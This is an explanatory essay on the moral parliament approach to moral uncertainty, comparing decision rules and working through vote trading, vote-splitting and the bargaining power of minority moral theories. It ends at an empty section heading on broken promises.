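# The moral parliament and vote trading by minority values

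## Moral uncertainty and the proposal of a parliament

The moral parliament is a model of how someone should act when they do not know which moral theory is correct. They imagine an assembly in which each theory they find plausible has delegates in proportion to how probable they think it is. The delegates bargain, trade votes and then vote, and the person does what the assembly decides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, predicted that even a theory with few delegates would win some of the issues its delegates care about most. Much of the later argument about the model is about whether that would happen and under what rules.

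Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who has £20 and can either eat out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all this and still not know whether she has to donate, because she is unsure how strong her duties to distant strangers are, and more research on bed nets would not resolve this. She has a credence in each moral view, meaning the probability she gives it.

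In the seventeenth century, Catholic theologians debated how to act when unsure what is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, at first often in connection with abortion.

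Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that moral uncertainty poses a problem to solve. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever that person believes about morality. Harman argues that if it did depend on moral beliefs, ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse, and it isn't one. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. Jane is inclined to think that animal welfare has no moral value but is not sure. If she orders the foie gras, she risks doing wrong and gains nothing, which seems a mistake even if animals turn out not to matter. The parliament and its rivals all assume that there is some standard for how a person ought to act given their moral uncertainty.

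### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare the rival rules using another example about a meal. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and she would benefit most from the pie and least from the curry. She divides her credence among four views.

| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
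| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40% | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count too, clams hardly at all | 30% | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Animal Welfare: all animals count | 10% | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |

The first three views are forms of utilitarianism, under which only the option that produces the most welfare is permissible. Even the harmless curry is therefore wrong under two of them.

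The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which one has the highest credence. Under this rule Kira orders the pork pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. The rule's main fault is that its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who has 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in egoism, and then notices that utilitarianism comes in ten equally plausible varieties. Each variety now has 9 per cent, so egoism becomes the favourite, and anyone following the rule must do what they are 90 per cent sure is wrong.

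Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule of following one's favourite theory in 2014, proposed that two theories are versions of one theory only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories differ. But counting theories this finely can leave the favourite with hardly any credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a person with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. Even if all 98 agree against utilitarianism in a particular choice, the rule still favours utilitarianism. Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that over a series of choices the rule can lead a person to a result that is worse in expectation than some available alternative on every theory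 they find plausible.

The obvious repair is to compare options instead of theories. Under My Favourite Option, one does whatever is most likely to be permissible. Kira's credence that a dish is permissible is 40 per cent for the pie, 30 per cent for the curry and 50 per cent for the linguine (30 from Vertebrate Welfare and 20 from No Pork). So she orders the linguine, however the theories are split.

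Like My Favourite Theory, this rule takes no account of the stakes. On Human Welfare, the order matters only for how much good one dinner does Kira. On the other views, it may involve the slaughter of creatures whose suffering counts, or the breach of an absolute prohibition, but the rule gives these no extra weight. A case from MacAskill and colleagues shows the fault more clearly. Susan, a doctor, thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally and that it doesn't. Of her three options, the first is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. Although the third has no chance of being permissible, it is surely the one she should take.

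### Expected choiceworthiness

To take account of stakes one needs scores as well as verdicts. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, is the rule that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend as the default where such scores exist and theories share a scale. Each theory assigns each option a number for how strong the reasons for choosing it are, and the person picks the option with the highest average, weighted by credence:

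$$EC(A) = \sum_i p_i \, CW_i(A)$$

Here $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $CW_i(A)$ is the score of option $A$ on that theory. This approach applies the standard way of handling uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about morality.

Newberry and Ord say that the rule would plausibly favour the curry for Kira's dinner, but they give no scores. Some invented scores show how the rule could reach that result.

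| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 0.3 | −50 | 2 | 1 |
| Animal Welfare | 0.1 | −50 | −20 | 1 |
| No Pork | 0.2 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | −38.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The pie loses on any scoring even roughly like this one. The choice between the linguine and the curry depends on how much the clams count against the linguine on Animal Welfare, which has 10 per cent of Kira's credence. The linguine is one point better than the curry on views that have 70 per cent of her credence, and the two are level on No Pork. The curry therefore wins only if the linguine is more than seven points worse on Animal Welfare.

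The figure of seven points assumes a scale that the theories share. MEC requires intertheoretic comparisons, which compare how much is at stake on one theory with how much is at stake on another. These may be manageable among Kira's utilitarian views, since they all deal in welfare and differ over whose welfare counts. But an absolute ban on pork provides no basis for scoring a violation at minus 100 points rather than minus 100,000. Even a shared concern with welfare is not always enough to make theories comparable. Bostrom considers an act that raises total happiness by 5 units and lowers average happiness by 2, and asks what someone should do if they are unsure whether to maximise the total or the average.

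One proposed remedy is to rescale the theories so that they have equal influence before they are weighted by credence, for instance by giving their scores the same variance across all possible options. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the variance then depends on how one weights them, which there may be no principled way to do.

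The other problem is fanaticism, where a very improbable theory determines the choice because the stakes on that theory are enormous. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99 and not lying scores 0. The remaining 1 per cent goes to an absolutist view on which no consequences can justify a lie. If lying scores minus infinity on that view, its average score is also minus infinity, and Doug must let ten people die because of a view he almost entirely rejects. Any finite penalty above about 989 points would have the same result.

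The book's main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. A tiny credence in an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers upsets ordinary decisions in the same way, so whatever solves that case should solve Doug's. The book also suggests treating absolutism as a bare ranking of options, with no magnitudes to put into the sum. The first reply seems a fair defence of MEC against its rivals, but it relies on a solution yet to be found, since the book concedes that nobody has a wholly satisfactory one for the factual version either. Anyone who finds Doug's result intolerable has reason to look for a rule under which a theory's influence does not grow with the stakes it assigns.

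Newberry and Ord also object that MEC tends to favour options that are very good on one theory and very bad on another over compromises. Suppose option A scores 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. If the first theory has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the better of A and B always averages at least 5, so C never wins for any $w$. (Changing the exchange rate between the theories amounts to changing $w$.) If C instead scores 6 on both, it wins only when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Newberry and Ord argue that negotiating delegates are better placed to find a compromise. How poor a compromise the delegates would accept must depend on what each side expects if the talks fail.

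### The parliament

According to Newberry and Ord, Bostrom first suggested a parliament in 2006 and then developed the idea with Toby Ord. Bostrom first published it on 1 January 2009, in a few paragraphs on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he mentioned that he and Ord were working on a paper. Ten years later the forum user richard_ngo (2019), in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, was surprised to find no paper setting the idea out and noted that the source people linked to most was still the blog post. Newberry and Ord set the idea out formally in a technical report in 2021.

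In the 2009 version, a decision-maker lists mutually exclusive moral theories that might be true and gives each a probability. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues and then vote, believing falsely that a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome. This belief is meant to stop a majority from simply ruling. The decision-maker then acts on the result.

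More probable theories get more influence this way. Yet Bostrom writes that "even a relatively weak theory can still get its way on some issues". Its delegates can prevail on issues that are extremely important under that theory by giving up influence over matters that other delegates rate more highly. In his post, he gives the example of a person with 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 per cent in egoism. Bostrom expects the parliament to follow egoism on most matters and make some concessions where utilitarianism has most at stake. The person might give part of their income to research on existential risks, such as human extinction, and otherwise live completely selfishly.

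Under My Favourite Theory, the person in Bostrom's example gives nothing. Under MEC, they give away every pound that does more than nine times as much good on the utilitarian scale as it does harm on the egoist one, assuming the two scales can be compared. That could be nearly all their money if the research is as valuable as some utilitarians think. Under the parliament, the donation falls somewhere in between, at a point the delegates settle by bargaining. The post does not specify that point or derive the concession from an explicit account of how they bargain.

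Bostrom acknowledged that the model was "a kind of metaphor", not literally and exactly correct, and "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord defined it more precisely, proposing that an option is appropriate for a person if that person's moral parliament endorses it. In the simplest case, the parliament has a hundred delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. They tentatively proposed a voting rule, but they describe the parliament as a family of possible solutions, since real parliaments differ in how they vote and who sets the agenda. In 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still called the approach "so far extremely underspecified" in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, so much so that one largely could not tell how it would behave.

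The model is loosely specified, but it addresses each of the faults in the earlier rules. Ninety utilitarian delegates cast ninety votes whether they sit as one party or as ten. Delegates can bargain harder over issues that matter more on their theory, so stakes count, but only relative to other issues on the same theory. Nobody has to compare a broken prohibition with a quantity of suffering. An absolutist view with 1 per cent of the credence has one delegate, however terrible lying is on that view.

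Kira's parliament has 40 delegates for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Sixty of them strongly oppose the pie. The ten from Animal Welfare oppose the linguine almost as strongly and have a strong incentive to persuade the others against it. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, though many prefer another dish, and Newberry and Ord judge it the most plausible outcome. They do not claim to have proved this, because the case omits too much about what each group would give up.

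The curry wins there as a compromise. The delegates can't trade votes because they are deciding only one question. Newberry and Ord note that one could convene the parliament for a single meal, for all future dinners or for every choice in a lifetime, and that a wider agenda leaves more room for deals but makes it much harder to work out what the delegates would decide. Bostrom's prediction about weak theories applies to the wider agendas, because it requires at least two issues and delegates who disagree about which matters more.

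## Proportional chances voting and the hidden plurality rule

Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, under which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. In their moral parliament, as in Bostrom's, the delegates bargain and vote believing that this rule applies. The decision-maker then uses plurality voting instead, choosing the option with the most votes.

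The decision-maker first sets the motions, each with its list of options. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to common sense. The delegates then negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, add new options to a motion, or agree to vote for a compromise. Finally, each delegate votes for one option on each motion.

### The purpose of each half

Under plurality voting, a vote matters only if it is pivotal, meaning that changing it would change the outcome. Fifty-one delegates who always agree can settle every motion, and they have no reason to offer anything for the other 49 votes. Under the lottery, every vote counts for the same amount. If a delegate's theory gives option $x$ the score $u(x)$, then moving one vote out of $N$ from $x$ to $y$ changes the expected score by

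$$\frac{u(y)-u(x)}{N}$$

whatever the other delegates do. In a parliament of 100, each vote is worth one percentage point of probability. The 51 can guarantee their option a 51 per cent chance and no more, so the remaining votes are worth bargaining for. Bostrom described this as eliminating "the artificial 50% threshold" that gives a majority bloc absolute power.

The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar (1984) proposed electing legislators by a lottery that draws one ballot at random in each district, so that a candidate with 60 per cent of the vote would have a 60 per cent chance of the seat. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, extended the idea to groups making decisions directly, and argued that such a lottery is democratic and treats voters equally, since each has the same chance of casting the deciding vote. Majority rule, by contrast, can leave a permanent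 minority with no influence.

The drawback of drawing lots is that unpopular options sometimes win. If a person drew lots on 100 separate motions, and a lone delegate with a 1 per cent chance in each draw held out for an extreme option every time, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of those options won. The draw may also leave voters less satisfied on average. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, simulated over 2.5 million group decisions under various voting rules and scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 for the least preferred option to 100 per cent for the favourite. Average satisfaction was about 67 per cent under plurality voting and 57 per cent when a randomly drawn ballot decided. Those voters were not delegates striking deals, so the gap in a moral parliament could be quite different, but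 the result does suggest a reason not to hold the draw.

The hidden plurality rule avoids both problems, but it makes the minority's chance of winning imaginary. If ten delegates refuse every deal and vote for their favourite against a united ninety, they believe they have a 10 per cent chance of winning, but they are certain to lose. Newberry and Ord say the arrangement would still resist the tyranny of the majority. If so, it does this entirely through what the majority concedes during the talks.

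### Random dictator

Economists and voting theorists know a similar rule, called "random dictator" or "random ballot", which picks one voter at random and does what that voter wants. The chances are calculated the same way, and the two rules would be identical if the delegates never bargained. Newberry and Ord object to the name "random dictator" because their delegates do bargain, so the deciding vote may be one that a delegate agreed to cast for a compromise, in which case nobody has dictated the outcome.

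Whether the delegates would vote for the compromise depends on what holds them to their agreements. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, describe ten voters, of whom six favour option A and four favour B, while all ten like a third option, C, almost as much as their favourite. Suppose each voter scores their favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and the remaining option at 0. If everyone votes for their favourite, the lottery is worth 0.6 to each of the six and 0.4 to each of the four. If everyone votes for C, each voter gets 0.9, so all ten have reason to agree on it.

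But every voter can do better still by breaking the agreement. If one of the six switches from C to A, a tenth of the probability moves to A and that voter's expected score rises from 0.9 to 0.91. If all the voters switch, the probabilities return to what they were before the agreement. Heitzig and Simmons proved that when a randomly drawn ballot decides, a voter always does best by marking their true favourite. Their solution was to add a second ballot for proposing a consensus, with the lottery as the fallback if the proposals are not unanimous. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) develops a method in which voters approve a compromise on condition that enough others do.

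So the lottery alone gives delegates a reason to want a compromise but not to vote for one. Newberry and Ord claim that their rule creates a strong incentive to compromise, but it does so only if delegates can make binding or conditional agreements.

### Kira's parliament again

Newberry and Ord's judgement that Kira's delegates would settle on the lentil curry is hard to reconstruct if dinner is the only motion. On Human Welfare, the curry is the worst of the three dishes because Kira benefits least from it, so that view's 40 delegates would prefer any lottery that gives another dish a chance. The other delegates could win them over by conceding something on another motion or proposing a new animal-free dish that Kira likes. Otherwise, the 40 have no reason to stop voting for the pork pie.

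The 30 delegates for Vertebrate Welfare prefer the linguine, and the 10 for Animal Welfare want the curry. The 20 for No Pork find both dishes permissible. If nobody strikes a deal, the result depends on how these 20 happen to vote.

| No Pork's 20 votes | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry | Most votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for linguine | 40 | 50 | 10 | Linguine |
| Half for each | 40 | 40 | 20 | Pie and linguine tie |
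| All for curry | 40 | 30 | 30 | Pork pie |

The curry would need 31 more votes to beat the pie's 40. These would have to come from the 50 delegates for No Pork and Vertebrate Welfare, including at least 11 from Vertebrate Welfare, who would give up a dish they slightly prefer. The Animal Welfare delegates badly want them to switch, but with only one motion on the agenda, they have nothing to offer in return.

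The last row is more worrying. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, but Kira may still eat it because they divided their votes between two alternatives. The lottery gives them no reason to vote together, since they believe the pie has a 40 per cent chance however they distribute their own 60 votes.

### Vote-splitting

Harras, a commenter on Bostrom's original post, raised this problem in general form. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, took it up again. Suppose that 80 of 100 delegates divide evenly among five nearly identical options, so that each option gets 16 votes. If the other 20 delegates all vote for a rival option that the 80 consider terrible, the rival wins by 20 votes to 16.

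The 80 would not have seen this coming. Say that each of them scores their own version at 100, the other four versions at 99 and the rival at 0. With the votes split, each expects

$$0.16 \times 100 + 0.64 \times 99 = 79.36$$

If they all united behind one version, its 16 original supporters would expect 80, but the other 64 delegates would expect only 79.2. Under the lottery they believe in, uniting would not reduce the rival's chance of winning and would leave four of the five groups slightly worse off. Under the plurality rule that actually applies, they lose to the rival because they split their votes. Had they known, they could have won by 21 to 20 if five of them had switched to a single other version.

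Bargaining could still save them, because they think the rival has a 20 per cent chance and consider it terrible. They should therefore be willing to concede a lot on other motions to get its 20 supporters to give it up. The objection is strongest when those 20 care too much about this motion to trade their votes, or when there is no other motion to trade on.

Vote-splitting also weakens the argument that the parliament gives the same result however one counts theories. That argument assumes that the ten varieties of utilitarianism in Newberry and Ord's example agree about the choice. If each variety favours a slightly different option, the ten options get 9 votes each and egoism wins with 10, as it does under My Favourite Theory.

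A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that the problem arises only when a motion has more than two options, so the parliament could hold only yes-or-no votes. In a vote between the rival and any one of the five versions, the 80 would win easily. But somebody must then decide which pairs of options come to a vote and in what order, and Bostrom had acknowledged that the model has no rule for setting the agenda. The restriction also fits badly with the delegates' job of inventing compromises, because a compromise is usually a third option.

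A two-option vote also doesn't help a minority with a great deal at stake. Another participant imagined a single decision in which one theory considers A vastly worse than B, while a slightly more probable theory considers A a tiny bit better. With 51 delegates for A, 49 for B, and nothing else to trade, A wins. The delegates' belief that a lottery will decide the vote makes no difference, because they have no deal to make. Someone suggested adding dummy motions that would never take effect, so that the 49 had something to bargain with. The delegates would then also have to be unaware that these motions were dummies.

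The other suggested repair was approval voting, in which each delegate may vote for any number of options. If the 80 approve all five versions, each version gets 80 votes and the rival gets 20. Whether they would do so depends on how they think the lottery works, which the suggestion doesn't specify. If they believe that an option's chance is its share of all approvals, they will approve all five, since 400 approvals against 20 reduce the rival's apparent chance to below 5 per cent. But the 20 delegates then no longer have a fifth of the influence, and any party can increase its share by proposing near-copies of its favourite. If the 80 instead believe that the decision-maker will draw one ballot and choose at random among the options approved on it, each delegate does best by approving only their own version, and the votes split as before.

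Under both repairs, delegates still choose their votes to suit one rule while the decision-maker counts them under another. This mismatch can cause problems besides vote-splitting. For example, a party with 51 votes on a two-option motion might sell two of them, believing this would lower its chance of winning by two percentage points, and lose the motion outright.

### If the delegates knew the real rule

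Telling the delegates the truth would allow the 80 to coordinate, but it would also remove the majority's reason to compromise. Heitzig and Simmons point out that in the example of the ten voters, the six will block C and get A if they know the majority's favourite will win whenever the talks fail. Heitzig and colleagues add that such a majority need not argue, since it can wait for the vote. Approval voting would not prevent this, because a group with more than half the votes can guarantee its option under that rule too.

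In Bostrom's example, 90 delegates represent egoism and 10 represent utilitarianism. If the 90 know that the option with the most votes wins, they have no reason to give anything to research on existential risks, whatever the 10 offer on other motions, because they can already win those motions too. Bostrom's prediction that a weak theory would get its way on some issues therefore holds in this example only if the delegates are mistaken about the rule.

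In Kira's parliament, by contrast, no group has 51 votes, so every group needs allies whether or not it knows the rule. Once the 60 opponents of the pie understand that splitting their votes could let it win, they have a strong reason to unite. They are more likely to settle on the linguine, since it is Vertebrate Welfare's first choice and No Pork doesn't object to it. Here, knowing the rule protects the delegates from an outcome that most of them strongly oppose, though it doesn't help the 10 who care about clams.

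The decision-maker can coherently imagine delegates who falsely believe that a lottery decides each vote. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through the deception over time, but argue that one is free to stipulate that imaginary members do not. This is easiest to accept if the parliament meets only once. If it meets repeatedly and its members remember the results, a party that has had 10 per cent of the vote on 50 motions and never won should become suspicious, because the chance of that under a real lottery is about half of one per cent. The decision-maker would then have to imagine delegates who forget or cannot draw the inference, which could be harder to arrange in an AI able to inspect its own decision process. A real lottery would remove the need for deception, but the decision-maker would sometimes have to act on a view they almost entirely reject.

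## How a small party can win the issue it cares most about

The pretended lottery gives even a small party's votes some value to other delegates. Bostrom's prediction that such a party can win the issues it cares about most depends on more than that, and the argument for it needs at least four premises:

1. The parliament decides several issues together.
2. The parties have different priorities, so that the minority's most important issue matters less to the majority, compared with the other issues.
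3. The minority's votes on those other issues are worth something to the majority.
4. Delegates keep their promises.

If all four hold, some exchange of votes leaves both parties better off than voting without a deal. How much the minority can gain depends on the numbers.

### Ten issues and a hundred delegates

In the 2014 LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one participant suggested studying a parliament of 100 delegates who vote on ten bills and know how much each bill matters to everyone else. The participant gave no scores, so the ones here are illustrative. A minority party has 10 delegates, a majority party has 90, and they disagree on every issue. Each score shows how much better winning an issue is than losing it, according to the party's own theory.

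| Party | Issue 1 | Each of issues 2 to 10 | All ten issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (10 delegates) | 100 | 1 | 109 |
| Majority (90 delegates) | 1 | 10 | 91 |

The two rows use separate scales, so the minority's 100 points don't necessarily represent more of anything than the majority's 10. None of the steps below depends on comparing them.

Without a deal, the minority has a 10 per cent chance of winning each issue, which is worth 0.1 × 109 = 10.9 points to it. The majority has a 90 per cent chance, worth 0.9 × 91 = 81.9 points. If the minority votes with the majority on issues 2 to 10, and the majority votes with the minority on issue 1, every result is certain. The minority then gets 100 points and the majority gets 90. The majority gives up a 90 per cent chance of one point on issue 1, but its chance of winning each of the other issues, worth ninety points in total, rises from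 90 to 100 per cent.

The minority might not have to give up that many votes. Each vote on issue 1 is worth 0.01 points to the majority, and each vote on another issue is worth 0.1, so the majority would give up to ten votes on issue 1 for one vote on another issue. At that rate, the minority could get all 90 of the majority's votes on issue 1 for nine of its own, one from each of the other issues. It would then be sure of winning issue 1 and keep a 9 per cent chance on each of the others, for a total of 100.81 points, while the majority would stay at 81.9. Any deal between this one and the full swap benefits both sides. Predicting which of these deals the delegates would reach requires a theory of bargaining, because the four premises do not determine it.

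In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Harry Lloyd works through a similar trade between equal parties, but treats each theory as the owner of a share of a person's resources instead of a bloc of votes. Someone who is evenly split between two theories has 100 units to spend now and will have another 100 later. They can buy D only now, F only later, and E at either time. A unit of D, E or F scores 10, 2 or 1 on the first theory and 1, 2 or 10 on the second. If each theory always spends its half on the available option that it scores highest, each gets 750 points. If they agree to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, each theory in effect trades its say in the choice that matters less to it for control of the other choice, and each gets 1,100 points.

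### How much the majority will sell

The majority gave up issue 1 easily because it had only one point at stake there. Let $v$ be the majority's stake in the minority's favourite issue, $W$ its total stake in the others, and $p$ the minority's share of the delegates. Without a deal, the majority expects $(1-p)(v+W)$. With the full swap, it gets $W$. It gains from the swap only if

$$W > (1-p)(v+W), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad v < \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

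In the example, the limit is 0.1 × 90 / 0.9 = 10.

This limit doesn't depend on the minority's scores. If issue 1 were worth a million points to the minority instead of 100, the majority would still refuse the full swap whenever its own stake was above 10. This stops an improbable theory from taking over the parliament by claiming enormous stakes, but it also means that a minority can't win an issue just by caring intensely about it. The minority's condition for accepting the swap is easy to meet, since its favourite issue only has to be worth more to it than $p/(1-p)$ times all the others together, which is one point here.

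If the majority's stake is above the limit, it may still sell some of its votes. Suppose issue 1 is worth 40 points to the majority, so that each vote on it is worth 0.4. The minority can offer 90 votes on the other issues (ten on each of nine), worth 9 points to the majority in all. The majority will therefore sell at most 9 / 0.4 = 22.5 votes, which brings the minority to 32.5. In general, the largest share of the votes on its favourite issue that the minority can reach is

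$$s = p\left(1+\frac{W}{v}\right)$$

with a ceiling of 1.

| Majority's stake in issue 1 | Most votes the minority can reach | Result if plurality secretly decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Minority wins |
| 10 | 100 | Minority wins |
| 20 | 55 | Minority wins |
| 25 | 46 | Minority loses |
| 40 | 32.5 | Minority loses |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | Minority loses |

The figures from the second row down assume that the minority gives up all its influence on the other nine issues and that the majority gains nothing from the deal. If the majority insists on gaining something, the minority gets fewer votes.

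Under a real lottery, the minority would do well even when the majority's stake is 40. Its chance of winning issue 1 would rise from 10 to 32.5 per cent, and it would give up only nine issues that matter little to it. If plurality secretly decides, the extra votes don't help, because the minority still loses by 67.5 to 32.5. It needs 51 votes to win, so it has to buy 41, and the majority will sell that many only if its stake is below about 22. When the stake is between 10 and 22, the pretence helps the minority, because it is certain to win an issue it could have lost under a real lottery.

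Lloyd describes another all-or-nothing purchase. Kathleen divides her credence between a theory that favours global health and one that favours future generations. The side that favours future generations would like her to do climate research, but suppose she can do this only as a full-time career. That side must then buy all of the other side's share of her working hours or none. If it can't buy them all, Kathleen works in software and divides her donations between the two causes. Both sides know what the purchase requires, whereas delegates who think a lottery will decide the outcome don't know what winning requires, so they may spend all their votes on an issue they have no chance of winning.

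The limit also depends on the size of the minority and the length of the agenda. With the original scores, a party of 20 could get the full swap for any stake up to 22.5. A single delegate's limit is about 0.9, just below the majority's one-point stake, though that delegate could still collect 91 votes. Each further issue worth 10 points to the majority raises the limit for a party of ten by about 1.1. The agenda would need 36 such issues, instead of nine, before the majority gave up one worth 40. A longer agenda gives a small party more of what Newberry and Ord call "negotiating capital", and they describe delegates as free to spend as much or as little of it on a decision as they like.

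This arithmetic holds only if the value of winning one issue does not depend on the others. Another participant on LessWrong gave a counterexample with two bills, one declaring that cows are people and the other that we shouldn't eat people. A delegate who opposes eating humans but not cows would change sides on the second bill if the first passed. Such links could ruin the minority's deal. If issue 1 is whether to fund a research programme and issue 2 is whether to let anyone work on it, the minority could undo its win on issue 1 by trading away its votes on issue 2, even if it cares little about issue 2 by itself.

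### Only one decision

With only one issue on the agenda, $W$ is zero and so is the limit. A participant in the LessWrong discussion raised this "degenerate case", imagining a slim and nearly indifferent majority, and saw three possible responses. The first was to exclude such cases, which seemed wrong because a person might have an important decision to make on their deathbed. The second was to let the majority win, which seemed "pretty terrible". The third, which the participant favoured, was to take into account how strongly the delegates felt. The participant suspected that this would require limits on tactical voting. It would also require the intertheoretic comparisons that the parliament was meant to avoid.

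*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, describes a case in which the minority's weakness looks like a good thing. A runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers, and you can stop it by pushing a man, George, in front of it. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory that says you should push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The first theory's representative wants only to raise the chance that you push George, and the second's wants only to lower it, so they have nothing to agree on. If a lottery then decides, George has a 10 per cent chance of being killed.

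One of the three philosophers finds such randomising intuitively plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select, which means leaving George alone. Formal bargaining does not help the minority either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two theories and two options, if each side assumes that failed talks would lead to its worst outcome, the bargain is the same lottery weighted by credence.

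A minority could trade even over a single decision if it had something besides votes to offer, such as money. *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) models a single yes-or-no decision in which voters can buy and sell votes for money. Compared with the efficient outcome, the minority wins too rarely when the two groups' leaders arrange the trades and too often when individuals trade in an open market. Moral theories have no money, so in the parliament they have to trade votes on one issue for votes on another.

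A suggestion on LessWrong was that the delegates negotiate before they know which decision the person will face. Suppose the person will face only one of the ten issues in the example, each with equal probability. Every expected value is then a tenth of what it was. The full swap gives the minority 10 and the majority 9, compared with 1.09 and 8.19 without a deal, so they still agree to it. If issue 1 comes up, the minority wins it, even though the person never faces a second decision.

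This seems the best of the repairs, but someone has to specify which decisions the delegates thought possible and how likely each one was. How much the minority can offer in a trade depends on how much the majority cares about the decisions on that list, so the person choosing the list could largely choose the result.

Even people with many decisions to make have to choose how many to bring to the parliament at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On the utilitarian view, it is slightly better to kill the one person and much better to give the money to reducing extinction risk. On the common-sense view, it is slightly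 better to help the homeless and much worse to kill.

If Jenny considers both choices together, each side gets what matters most to it, so she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction. If she considers them separately, each is decided by a lottery with even odds, and any of the four combinations could result. For example, she could kill one person and give the money to the homeless, which is worse on both theories than the deal between the two sides.

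Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this problem disappears entirely only if the parliament settles everything in one enormous, impractical decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a smaller agenda that covers whatever the person can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both choices today, though she couldn't decide on the rest of her life. The rule is sensible, but it oddly implies that a person who can plan further ahead may give their minority views more influence.

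### When priorities coincide or collide

A long agenda does not help the minority if the majority has the same priorities. Suppose both have 100 points at stake in issue 1 and one point in each of the others. The majority would give at most a hundredth of a vote on issue 1 for one vote on a lesser issue, and the minority would accept no less than that. Neither can gain by trading, so each keeps its original chances.

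This affects how much the person in Bostrom's example would donate. Suppose the 10 utilitarian delegates and the 90 egoists disagree only about the person's income, and each party values every pound equally. The lottery is then worth a tenth of the income to the utilitarians, and no trade could make both parties better off than the lottery does. To get a larger donation, the utilitarians would have to concede something else that the egoists value more than the extra money, such as how the person spends their free time.

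The minority also fares badly when the majority strongly opposes it on its favourite issue. If the majority's stake in issue 1 is 1,000 points and each of the others is still worth 10, all 90 of the minority's spare votes will buy less than one vote. George's case is plausibly like this. Adding nine everyday issues to the agenda would not help the delegates who want to push him if, on the majority's theory, killing him is worse than losing all nine. The majority would not agree to sell all its votes even if killing him were only a ninth as bad as losing all nine. Bostrom's prediction allows for such cases, since he expected the parliament to pursue unusual aims only where these did not infringe too much on what other major theories treat as central.

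A majority that hardly minds losing can be difficult to trade with for the opposite reason. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a charity asks a man to save a child's life with the few thousand dollars he has put aside for his dream car. He mostly believes a common-sense view that permits either choice, but he also has some credence in the philosopher Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which he ought to donate. The Singer representative badly wants the common-sense representative's share of the money but has nothing to offer for it, because the common-sense representative is equally content with either outcome.

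The three philosophers conclude that the man may donate everything, or only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view and spend the rest on the car. Even though the majority doesn't object to the minority's aim, the minority can't count on getting more than its own share.

### Broken promises and open majority rule

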